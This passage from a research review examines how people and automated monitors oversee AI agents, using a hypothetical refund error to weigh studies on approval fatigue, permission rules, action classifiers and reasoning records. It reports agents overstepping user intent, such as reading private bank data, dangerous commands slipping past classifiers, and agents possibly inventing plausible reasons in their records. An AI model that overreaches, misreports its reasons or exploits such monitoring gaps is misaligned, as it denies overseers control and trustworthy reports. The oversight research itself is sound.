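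Tang and colleagues state that people avoided more manipulations under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks. However, their figures for each task show improvements in only ten, with four ties at 100% and two declines.

Much of the success may belong to Operator. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising it avoided those 11 at least 90% of the time, but did much worse on the five where the agent had asked:

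| Manipulation | Person alone | Person supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Misleading claims that registration is required | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Each percentage comes from about a dozen people or fewer, but the pattern suggests that an agent's request for confirmation does not give people the information they need to answer it well.

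People also noticed slightly fewer manipulations while supervising the agent, reporting no awareness of one in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling, meaning that participants followed the agent's path and overlooked the rest of the page. One participant said that the agent had clicked on a product before they had seen the others. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices, for instance by assuming that it had picked the cheapest item. Working out the agent's reasons may have left them less attention for the website.

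People often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, so they could avoid a manipulation without noticing it. Stopping is cautious and requires little understanding, but it leaves the task unfinished and depends on the agent's behaviour looking odd.

### From noticing an error to correcting it

In the aquarium task, people could notice an error and still end up with a wrong answer. Three participants saw that the agent had estimated the youth price but still did not get the right total. The two who noticed the assumption about residency asked for the residents' price, but the agent failed to carry out both requests properly. A study that records only the final result would count these people with those who noticed nothing. The controlled study has the opposite limitation, since its participants judged whether an answer was right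 but were never asked to fix it.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined several ways of supervising an agent. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), the choice of approach affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. A retailer that changes how its team leaders supervise an agent could therefore reduce the number of wrong refunds they face without making them better at correcting one.

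Operators also need controls for correcting the errors they find. Magentic-UI's users wanted to go back to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. When the agent asked for approval, they wanted to be able to suggest an alternative as well as accept or refuse. Some also wanted to edit an assumption and have the agent act on the change. In the refund case, the team leader could replace the assumption "version 6 is in force" with the current version, and the agent would recalculate the amount as 42 euros. The team leader would still have to recall the original payment, because it is already pending.

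HANSEL and VibeTrace offer some of these controls. With HANSEL, a user who sees that the agent searched for flats in the wrong city can change the location on the reopened page. With VibeTrace, a user can start a new branch from any earlier step and keep the work before it. After an agent built a web application in a style he disliked, one user returned to the point just before development began and told the agent to ask about the design first. This case comes from a study of eight experts with no comparison group. In a larger test on coding tasks, an automated checker supplied the corrections, so the test did not measure whether people could recognise when to intervene.

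### Finished runs and pending decisions

Most of these results come from people reviewing finished or recorded runs. Dhanorkar and colleagues treat such reviews as a different activity from monitoring an agent in real time, and the difference limits how far the results apply to operators. Participants in the controlled study knew they had to judge each answer, and half the answers were wrong. An operator first has to notice that a decision needs attention, and may see many correct decisions in a row before an error appears. Magentic-UI's first users worked with a running agent, but the researchers did not measure how quickly users noticed each error or whether they could still have reversed it.

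As a rough comparison, suppose the team leader needs two minutes to notice the refund payment, as in the earlier calculation, and one minute to recall it. If they took as long to find the error as participants in the controlled study, the total would be about seven and a half minutes with the ordinary trace and just under seven with the new interface. Both fit within the ten-minute window, so the 41 seconds saved would make no difference to this refund. Failing to find the error would make a difference, and participants missed 11 of 24 errors with each interface.

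## Which decisions should reach the operator, and how many can one person judge?

So far, the team leader has had only one refund to judge. Suppose that the retailer's agents now send 500 requests a day and that the team leader has six hours of attention to give them. Each request gets 43 seconds:

6 × 3,600 s ÷ 500 ≈ 43 s

If each review takes 390 seconds, the team leader can review about 55 requests in six hours, or 11% of the total. The 390 seconds is roughly the average for the two quicker summary designs in a small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people also thought aloud and wrote down their answers. Even at twice that speed, the team leader would review fewer than a quarter of the requests.

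Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed shorter reviews. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one case, the agent could send an auditor summary totals only, but the file it wanted to send contained raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

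| What the screen showed | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16 s | 55% | 92% |
| The exact details of the action | 23 s | 43% | 90% |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 39 s | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 33 s | 24% | 86% |

All four times are under 43 seconds, so a person could read 500 requests like these in six hours. But if 10 of the 500 refunds were wrong, a team leader with the best screen would approve two or three of the wrong ones and reject about 70 of the 490 correct ones. This estimate is rough, because the volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than a team leader would and worked for only about 20 minutes. The study was also not preregistered, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

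### How often people approve

Approval fatigue is when a person checks requests for approval less carefully as they accumulate. Developers of coding agents can look for it in their own data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of the agent's requests for permission to go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

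A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. The fact that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them is more informative, although a plan covers a whole task and so gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked the same command in 937 cases, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

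The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly. They were also working on projects that were not their own, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the results when it made the classifier the default, and did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test.

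Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examines about agents and files. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains. According to Anthropic, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that in practice let the agent run almost any code.

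Salerno and colleagues therefore warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, not growing trust. If the team leader has approved 200 refunds in a row, the retailer shouldn't conclude that the next 200 need no review.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) calculates how reviewer fatigue could change the number of actions worth sending to a person. Turan collected 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and labelled each as safe, needing approval, or needing to be blocked. A program used a language model to score the risk of most actions and sent those that scored above a threshold to a reviewer.

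His costs are very unequal. Sending a safe action for review costs 1, letting through an action that needed approval costs 5, and letting through one that someone should have blocked costs 50. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, the cheapest policy is to send almost everything. Turan then assumes that the reviewer tires:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the number of reviews so far, and C is how many reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

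| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the program sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending the reviewer more actions makes the system safer up to a point and then less safe, because routine reviews use up the attention needed to catch dangerous actions. The result comes from a simulation and follows largely from the assumed formula, as Turan acknowledges. The formula leaves out recovery after a break, and its reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, so a retailer whose refunds are mostly correct can't use 64% as a target.

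Turan also asked how far reviewers agree on which actions are risky. He measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Turan instructed three language models to play reviewers with different attitudes, and they scored 0.52, about halfway between chance and complete agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. These results show that a model's risk ratings depend on the attitude it is told to take, but they don't measure how much human reviewers would disagree.

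### What happened when people set their own rules

A retailer could also let its team leaders decide in advance which kinds of action need their approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in a preregistered experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were "overreach", such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

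Participants worked under one of three arrangements. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. In the third, they set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model selects | Own rules |
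|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action and 14.5 points lower than with the model's selection. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not save a statistically reliable amount of time, and participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

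Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, and they then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions the agent asked about. The agent's tasks required none of the private information it tried to access, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask".

We can't conclude from the last row of the table that setting rules made people more willing to approve, because Yan did not preregister the comparison and it covers different sets of decisions. Everyone saw prompts for all seven overreaching actions under the first two arrangements, but under the third, people saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Someone strict about private messages could choose "never" and so would not be among the people deciding whether to let the agent read them. The arrangements also differed in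 several other ways, including the number and timing of prompts.

The main result avoids the first problem because it includes every overreaching action, whether or not a prompt appeared. A smaller weakness is that Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with their own rules. Among participants recruited earlier, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

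The middle column matters most for a retailer that wants to select decisions automatically. The model sent the participants all seven overreaching actions and only three of the required ones, but the participants approved nearly half of the overreach. Some approvals were reasonable, since most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport about their flight. Still, selecting the right actions for review does not help much if the person then approves them.

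The group with the most prompts also blocked the most overreach. This is at most weak evidence against Turan's model, because the participants made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each, which is too short a test to learn much about fatigue.

### Rules for choosing which decisions to review

Companies often start by considering whether an action can be undone. Anthropic lets Claude Code read files without a check because reading changes nothing. It also allows edits inside the user's project, since the user can review them later and restore an earlier version. A classifier checks the remaining actions, such as shell commands and changes to files elsewhere.

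Other rules select actions that are expensive, uncertain or unfamiliar. The refund of 84 euros could pass all of these:

| Rule | Would the refund reach the team leader? |
|---|---|
| Review irreversible actions | Perhaps not, because the retailer can recall it for ten minutes |
| Review refunds above 100 euros | No |
| Review decisions when the agent is unsure | No, if the agent found version 6 and no sign of a newer policy |
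| Review unfamiliar actions | No, because the agent pays refunds every day |
| Review decisions with a missing check | Yes, because the agent did not confirm that version 6 is in force |

The last rule depends on software that can detect missing evidence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this. It records which files the agent used to make each new file, and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. If a link in the history is missing, the verdict is "unknown", and the monitor does not treat the action as safe. The history can also reveal when individually harmless steps combine to cause harm, as with the invoice rows. If a rule checked each action alone, that transfer would look like an ordinary file going to an approved auditor. In a test with 120 violations, the monitor detected 89.2% of them.

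A rule that sends uncertain decisions to the operator can catch only the mistakes a system makes with low confidence. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories so that it can apply a user's rules to them. When Yan simulated a rule of "never", the program let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. Most of the program's mistakes remained because it had made them with high confidence.

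A rule can also become narrower with experience. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could propose allowing that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues' warning applies here, because the user may have approved the messages out of fatigue. The retailer could check a sample of the team leader's past approvals before turning them into a permanent rule.

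### Models that sort actions into execute, ask or refuse

A model can judge each action in context instead of applying one rule to a whole category. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to execute actions that are clearly safe, refuse those that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, and ask when the user's intention or the target is unclear. The model asks about unclear actions rather than refusing them because a person's answer can make them acceptable.

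Unless "refuse" is the most likely response, the model calculates:

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

The agent executes the action if q is at or above a threshold the company sets, and otherwise asks. Suppose it gives the refund a 60% chance of "execute", 30% of "ask" and 10% of "refuse". Then q is 0.67, so the agent pays if the threshold is 0.5 and asks the team leader if it is 0.8. The company can therefore change the threshold to suit the number of staff available to answer questions, without retraining the model.

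Chen and colleagues measured how often models ask unnecessarily and how often they execute actions they should have asked about. General-purpose models often avoided one error by making more of the other. DeepSeek-V3 asked about only 3.7% of the safe actions but executed more than 57% of those that needed a question. Suppose 50 of the retailer's 500 requests need a question and the rest are safe. At these rates, the team leader would receive fewer than 40 requests, a manageable number, but at least 28 decisions that needed their attention would go ahead without it.

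In the researchers' tests, Safety Sentry kept the rates of unnecessary and missed questions low at the same time. One of its settings holds unnecessary questions to 5% or less, and another does the same for missed questions, but each makes more errors of the other kind. The comparison with other models favours Safety Sentry because its developers trained it on examples with the same kind of labels as the test, while the other models had only instructions. Two language models produced the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

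The best response also depends on how much time is left. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, trained a monitor with scores that change during a run:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of risk yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The step that causes the violation | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the violation, with time left to prevent harm | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
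| The last step at which anyone can prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the refund case, the risk becomes visible at event 24, when the agent reads version 6 without checking its date. A question at this point reaches the team leader before the agent submits the payment and starts the ten-minute countdown. If the monitor waits until the recall deadline is close, it should stop the payment without waiting for an answer.

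Across five sets of tests, StepSafe scored 53.0 on Youden's J, compared with 46.2 for the best competing open-source system. In percentage points, J is the share of unsafe cases a monitor catches minus the share of safe cases it wrongly stops. J gives the two error rates equal weight and doesn't show how many cases would reach a person. A monitor that catches 95% of unsafe cases and stops 42% of safe ones scores 53, and so does one that catches 58% and stops 5%. If 10 of 500 refunds were wrong, the first monitor would flag about 215 refunds and the second about 30.

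### What each kind of error costs

The developers of two coding agents have published error rates for the models that approve actions in place of a person:

| Check | Ordinary actions it blocked | Dangerous actions it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% | 17% |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% | 9.7% |

Anthropic measured the first error on 10,000 real actions and the second on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate of the second error for both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

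In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex. They used artificial examples to measure how many dangerous actions got through. For ordinary actions, they used requests that users had approved, so some of the refusals counted as errors may have been sensible responses to requests approved without careful checking.

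Wrongly blocking an action does little harm if the agent can find another way. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so only three reached a person. An action that Auto-review wrongly approves, however, goes ahead at once. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that Auto-review never sees actions inside the sandbox.

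For the retailer, the price of an unnecessary question is the team leader's time. At 30 euros an hour, a review of 390 seconds costs 3.25 euros. A review is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > C

If a wrong refund loses the retailer 42 euros and the team leader notices every error, the retailer should send the team leader any refund with at least an 8% chance of being wrong. This threshold rises to about 10% if the team leader misses 24% of errors, as the volunteers with the best screen did, and to 39% if they notice only a fifth, like the exhausted reviewer in Turan's model.

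The two stages of Anthropic's classifier illustrate the choice. Suppose its error rates also applied to refunds and 10 of the 500 were wrong. The first stage alone would flag about 51 refunds, including nine of the wrong ones, and reviewing them would take the team leader five and a half hours. Both stages together would flag about 10, including eight of the wrong ones.

The team leader has time for either option, but the first adds about 41 reviews, which cost 132 euros, to catch roughly one more wrong refund worth 42 euros. It would be worth the money only if each mistake cost the retailer more than about 127 euros, as deleting a customer database surely would. Either way, the team leader should also review a few unflagged refunds at random, because the retailer would otherwise have no regular way to learn how many wrong ones the classifier misses.

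## What should a structured reasoning record contain?

When a refund reaches the team leader, its record should show why the agent chose 84 euros and what it did not check. Researchers have proposed several sets of fields for such records, but most wrote for auditors, developers or other software. An operator therefore needs only some of these fields, plus a few that the researchers left out.

### The Agent Execution Record

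Vispute and Kadam designed the Agent Execution Record for agents that investigate faults unsupervised. In their example, programs can't connect to a payments database that runs on a cluster of three servers. A support ticket starts the agent automatically, and the agent fills in these fields as it works:

| Field | What it records | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who delegated the task, and with what permissions | The payments team's on-call staff, with read access to monitoring data |
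| Plan version | The current plan, and what made the agent change it | Version 2 replaces version 1 because of step 2 |
| Intent | Why the agent chose a step | Check the listeners to find the failing server |
| Observation | What the agent concluded from the result | The third server's listener is down, which explains the failed connections |
| Inference | How that conclusion affects what it does next | This is the immediate cause but not the root cause, so investigate the third server |
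| Evidence | The steps that support the final conclusion | Steps 2, 3 and 4 |
| Verdict | The conclusion, the agent's confidence in it, rejected explanations and proposed remedies | The third server ran out of memory |

The record also lists the documentation passages the agent received, three in this case, but not those it could have searched and didn't. In the refund case, the list would contain version 6 of the policy and no later version.

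Vispute and Kadam mainly want to compare reasoning across many runs. A team could ask how often its agent changes plan after the first step, or how often experts disagree with it when its confidence is below 0.7. The team could also give a new model the recorded tool results from an old case and check whether it reaches the same verdict. These questions are for people who maintain agents, who don't need the answers until the run is over.

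### How the plan changed

The agent first planned to check the database's network name, the listeners, the network itself and any recent changes. In step 1, it looked up the name and got the three expected addresses, so it ruled out a naming problem. In step 2, it found that the third server had no working listener. It then wrote a second plan, which replaced the last two checks with an examination of the third server's cluster software and system logs. In steps 3 and 4, it carried out that plan and reached the verdict about memory.

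An operator can see from the plan versions, but not from a list of tool calls, that the agent intended to review recent changes and then decided not to. An operator who is about to restart the server might want that review first, because a recent change could have caused the memory shortage.

The verdict also contains a weak reason. The agent ruled out a network fault between the servers because all of them were reachable, and it cited step 1 as proof. But step 1 was a name lookup, which returns the servers' addresses without contacting them. Step 2 offers better support, since the tool reported a status for all three servers, but the verdict does not cite it for this point. The record links each rejected explanation to a step, so a reader who follows the link can find the problem quickly, but the reason looks plausible to a reader who doesn't.

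### Must an agent record its reasons at the time?

Vispute and Kadam argue that an agent has to record its reasons while it works, because nobody can reliably recover them afterwards. They describe what existing software stores at step k, and what they want to know about that step, as follows:

Sₖ = (Mₖ, Cₖ, Tₖ)

Rₖ = (Iₖ, Oₖ, Nₖ, Pₖ)

The stored state (S) consists of the messages so far (M), the software's internal values (C) and the tool calls with their results (T). The reasoning (R) consists of the intent (I), observation (O), inference (N) and plan version (P). They claim that people cannot in general reconstruct R from S both faithfully and in a form that allows comparison between runs.

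In their main example, the pair of runs described at the start of this report, the agent checks the listener either because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer or because an error code points there. If S is identical in both runs, it can't show which reason the agent had. Janssen's criterion for logs follows the same logic.

However, S includes the messages, and Vispute and Kadam assume that the software keeps the full text of every model response. An agent that works through the layers in order has probably written down that plan, in which case the two stored states differ and a reader can tell them apart. How far the argument holds therefore depends on what the software stored and what the model wrote:

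| What is available later | Can a reader tell the two runs apart? |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and results only | No |
| The full text, in which the model gave its reason | Usually, though a person or program that extracts the reason may make mistakes |
| The full text, in which the model gave no reason | No |

In the last case, a mandatory field would have made the agent give a reason, but the agent could have invented a plausible one instead of reporting why it made the tool call. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this risk, which applies equally to reasons given in ordinary model text.

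They also point out that models word their reasons differently from run to run, so extracted text is hard to compare. Fixed fields help because a program can find each item in the same place. But the intent field in their own example holds a free-form sentence, so two runs could still word the same intent differently. To count how often agents check a listener for a particular reason, someone would still have to sort the sentences into categories.

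When the full text is stored, the argument shows only that extracting intents later is less reliable and less convenient than recording them during the run. Vispute and Kadam call later extraction possible but fragile, but they don't measure how often it fails. A direct test would have a language model extract the intents from stored text and compare them with those the agent recorded.

Operators want the record early for a different reason, which is to read the grounds for a payment as soon as it appears. The team leader can do this if the retailer's software submits a payment only after the agent has filled in the required fields. The Agent Execution Record would need a small change to support this. In the published example, a single entry contains the intent, the tool's result and the observation, so it is complete only after the action. For a payment, the software should save the intent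 and its grounds beforehand and add the result later.

### Three designs for other readers

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record for checking claims before an agent acts on them or stores them in its memory. (The name is an acronym, unrelated to the traces that interfaces show.) Under this proposal, a system may make no lasting change without a record that contains a verdict on the claim.

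A TRACE record sets out the claim, its type, the premises, the evidence, the objections and whatever is missing. It also has a field for the "warrant", the often unstated assumption that connects the premises to the claim. Chang and Chang demonstrate this with the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores because pupils who take music lessons score higher. The record splits it into three claims:

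- Pupils who take music lessons score higher. The record accepts this provisionally, if the data support it.
- Music lessons raise the scores. The record defers judgement, because family income could explain both the lessons and the scores, and it names the kind of study that would settle the matter.
- Schools should therefore fund music lessons. The record rejects this as stated, because it depends on the unproven second claim.

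In the refund case, the claim is that the customer should get 84 euros, and the premise is that version 6 allows full refunds for opened goods. The warrant is that version 6 applies to this return. Writing down the warrant makes the missing check much easier to see. The record would mark the claim as deferred and list "confirmation that version 6 is in force" as missing evidence.

The software that reads a TRACE record decides under its own rules how to act on the verdict, which does not itself stop or permit an action. The software must withhold the action if the record is incomplete or unreadable, and it may send the case to a person. The main readers are therefore programs, such as one that approves plans or one that decides what an agent remembers. In another of Chang and Chang's examples, a model predicts with high confidence that a flood rescue plan will succeed, although its scores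 show that it has little data on such conditions. The record defers the plan and requests a drone observation, after which the system approves a different route.

The evidence record in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* serves auditors, regulators and people who investigate incidents. It has six parts:

e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

For an action a, Π is the chain of people and agents through which authority passed, and D(a) is the control system's decision, such as allowing the action, narrowing it or referring it to a person. C contains the policy clauses behind that decision, and R shows whether each part of the infrastructure carried out the decision. The identifiers χ link the record to related ones, and the cryptographic seal μ reveals any later changes to the record.

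This record shows why the control system allowed an action, but not why the agent tried to take it. For the refund, it could show that the returns department had authorised the agent, that a clause permits refunds of up to 100 euros, and that the payment service accepted the request. These details would be correct, but they wouldn't lead the team leader to version 6. The system also seals the record only after the infrastructure has responded, so an operator could see at most a provisional version before then.

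Of these designs, only the SpotMe panel is built for the person using the system at that moment. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that watches a person explore a data website. Every 15 seconds, it reviews the previous 30 seconds of screen images, speech and mouse activity, then stays silent, asks whether the person wants help, or helps directly.

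Suppose a user reads a figure aloud as 70% when the chart shows 35%. SpotMe corrects the mistake, and its audit panel lists both numbers, the cursor position and the assistant's view of the situation. The panel also compares the downsides of staying silent with those of interrupting. It often includes an entry when SpotMe stays silent, too. For example, if the user has switched off help with interpretation, the entry shows what the assistant would have offered and that the setting prevented it.

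An event log normally omits such decisions because nothing happened. In the refund run, the policy search at event 23 returned two documents and the agent opened one. No event records the decision not to open the other, which might have been the current policy. The retailer could also record why its rules let a refund go through without review, which would help whoever later samples the unreviewed refunds.

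| Design | Purpose | Distinctive fields | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Execution Record | Compare reasoning across many runs | Intent, observation, inference, plan versions | Teams that maintain agents |
| TRACE | Decide whether a claim is sound enough to act on | Claim type, warrant, objections, missing evidence | Mostly other software |
| Five-plane evidence record | Establish who acted, under what authority and policy | Chain of authority, policy clauses, seal | Auditors, regulators and investigators |
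| SpotMe panel | Show why an assistant helped or stayed silent | Signals, costs of acting and of silence, decisions not to act | The person using the assistant |

### Six audit questions

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a fifth design and compares a reasoning record with an ordinary log. The proposed software takes a goal, lists the ways to achieve it, removes those that policies forbid and ranks the rest. It saves the choice in a "decision artifact", which should contain the goal, the policy versions, the circumstances, the options, the chosen plan, the rejected options and the reason for the choice.

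Chernov tested a prototype with published policies for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. Ten policies came with one example that complied and one that did not, and the prototype had to choose between the two. He compared its record with the log of an admission controller, a program that receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it. He then posed six questions that an auditor might ask and checked whether each record alone could answer them:

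| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did the system use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chernov chose the questions himself and most of the difference comes from what the two programs do. An admission controller never receives a list of options, so its log can't list the alternatives. The result still shows that a program that chooses among options can keep a useful record of them.

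The prototype answered all six questions even though its record was incomplete. Of the seven contents in Chernov's design, it recorded three fully and three in part, and left out the circumstances. It noted a policy's version only in the text that explained a rejection, a gap that would matter a great deal to the team leader. A refund record built the same way could answer all six questions about the 84 euros without mentioning version 6.

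The last question is also less demanding than it sounds. Chernov identified the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy check, and it matched the actual choice in all ten decisions. This shows that the recorded ranking and the choice agree. If the software had applied an outdated policy, this method would have reproduced the same wrong decision.

The comparison measures what a record contains, and nobody had to find the answers under time pressure. By that standard, the refund log also does well because event 24 identifies the policy version, but the team leader could not read all 60 events in time. Chernov leaves usefulness to practitioners for later evaluation, and the wording of explanations for operators to whoever builds the system.

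### Which designs have people tried?

None of the five papers reports a test with people who supervise agents. Vispute and Kadam describe an early deployment and a planned evaluation in which experts would rate the stated intent of 50 steps. Chang and Chang present their rescue case as an illustration and make no performance claims. The developer of the five-plane architecture ran a program on a thousand artificial workflows with some of the records missing. The program never ruled out an action that had taken place. That result is useful for an investigator with incomplete files, but it is little evidence of how the records would serve an operator who has ten minutes.

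Only SpotMe's developers studied how people used their system's record. Sixteen participants explored a website about fatal police use of force and later opened the audit panel. All 16 agreed that seeing the assistant's decisions to stay silent helped them understand how it decided. Before opening the panel, three had mistaken the assistant's silence for a delay or thought it was waiting for a question. Five disagreed with a decision or part of its justification even after seeing the reasons.

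Five participants could see what SpotMe had sensed but not how it had reached its conclusion. One asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" This suggests that the record of a refund should list the documents the agent read and connect the relevant passage to the refund amount.

The study provides limited evidence about operators. Participants were receiving help and did not have to stop an agent from doing harm. They rated their own understanding after a single session, and Khan and colleagues did not measure whether the panel helped them catch more mistakes. Earlier experiments with other displays found that people can become more confident without catching more mistakes, so high ratings are weak support for a design.

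### The refund record in full

SpotMe also shows how to keep a detailed record without displaying all of it. The software stores more than 20 fields for each decision. When the assistant intervenes, the main screen shows one sentence on what it detected and one on why it intervened, and the user can open the panel for more. The refund record below uses the same three levels. Its right-hand column shows who wrote each field and which log events support it.

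```
SHOWN FIRST
action        Refund 84.00 euros, order 7731, opened headphones    software, #59
grounds       Policy version 6: full refund for opened goods       agent, #24
not checked   Whether version 6 is still in force                  software, #1-#58
deadline      Recall until 14:12:10, then the payment is final     software, #60
choices       Recall / open current policy / let it stand          software

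OPENS ON REQUEST
purpose       Settle the customer's return                         agent
observation   Version 6 sets the rate for opened goods at 1.00     agent, #24
inference     1.00 x 84.00 = 84.00, so refund the full price       agent, #41
evidence      Price and condition; text of version 6               software, #12, #24
assumption    No earlier refund for this order (confirmed)         agent, #15
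alternatives  Search found 2 documents; agent opened 1             software, #23, #24
plan          Version 1: find order, read policy, calculate, pay   agent
authority     Returns department; refunds up to 100.00; valid      software

STORED ONLY
confidence    High                                                 agent
versions      Model, instructions and record format                software
run           R-318, 60 events, hash of event 60                   software
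response      What the screen showed, when, and what was done      software, #61
```

The software saves the action and the agent's fields before it submits the payment, and adds the deadline once the payment service replies. The agent writes seven of the 17 fields, and the software can fill in the other ten from recorded data. This reduces how much the team leader has to take on trust, but someone still has to check the agent's statements against the run.

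Each field's place depends on what the team leader needs it for:

| Field | Information need | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Action | To know exactly what they are allowing | First |
| Grounds | To compare the agent's reason with what they know about the policy | First |
| Not checked | To know where to look for a mistake | First |
| Deadline | To know how long they have and what happens if they do nothing | First |
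| Choices | To know what they can still do | First |
| Purpose | To make sense of an action that seems odd, which a refund for a return does not | On request |
| Observation, inference | To find the step where an error entered | On request |
| Evidence | To verify the grounds without searching the log | On request |
| Assumption | To rule out a specific worry, such as a duplicate refund | On request |
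| Alternatives | To find a better option after doubting this one | On request |
| Plan | To take over or restart the work partway through | On request |
| Authority | To confirm that the agent was allowed to pay, which software can normally check | On request |
| Confidence | None until the retailer knows how often it is right | Stored |
| Versions, run | None during the ten minutes, but developers and auditors need them | Stored |
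| Response | None, because it records the team leader's own action for an auditor | Stored |

Nobody has tested this arrangement as a whole, but some of these choices have indirect experimental support. In Mercado and colleagues' vehicle experiment, participants rejected more wrong plans when the display listed uncertainties, which favours putting the missing check first. Tatasciore and colleagues found that students rejected fewer wrong recommendations when the system was highly confident, which is a reason to hide the agent's confidence. The retailer could first compare the agent's confidence with the outcome of several hundred refunds, as Vispute and Kadam propose for their verdicts. If refunds with low confidence were wrong much more often, the confidence field might be worth showing.

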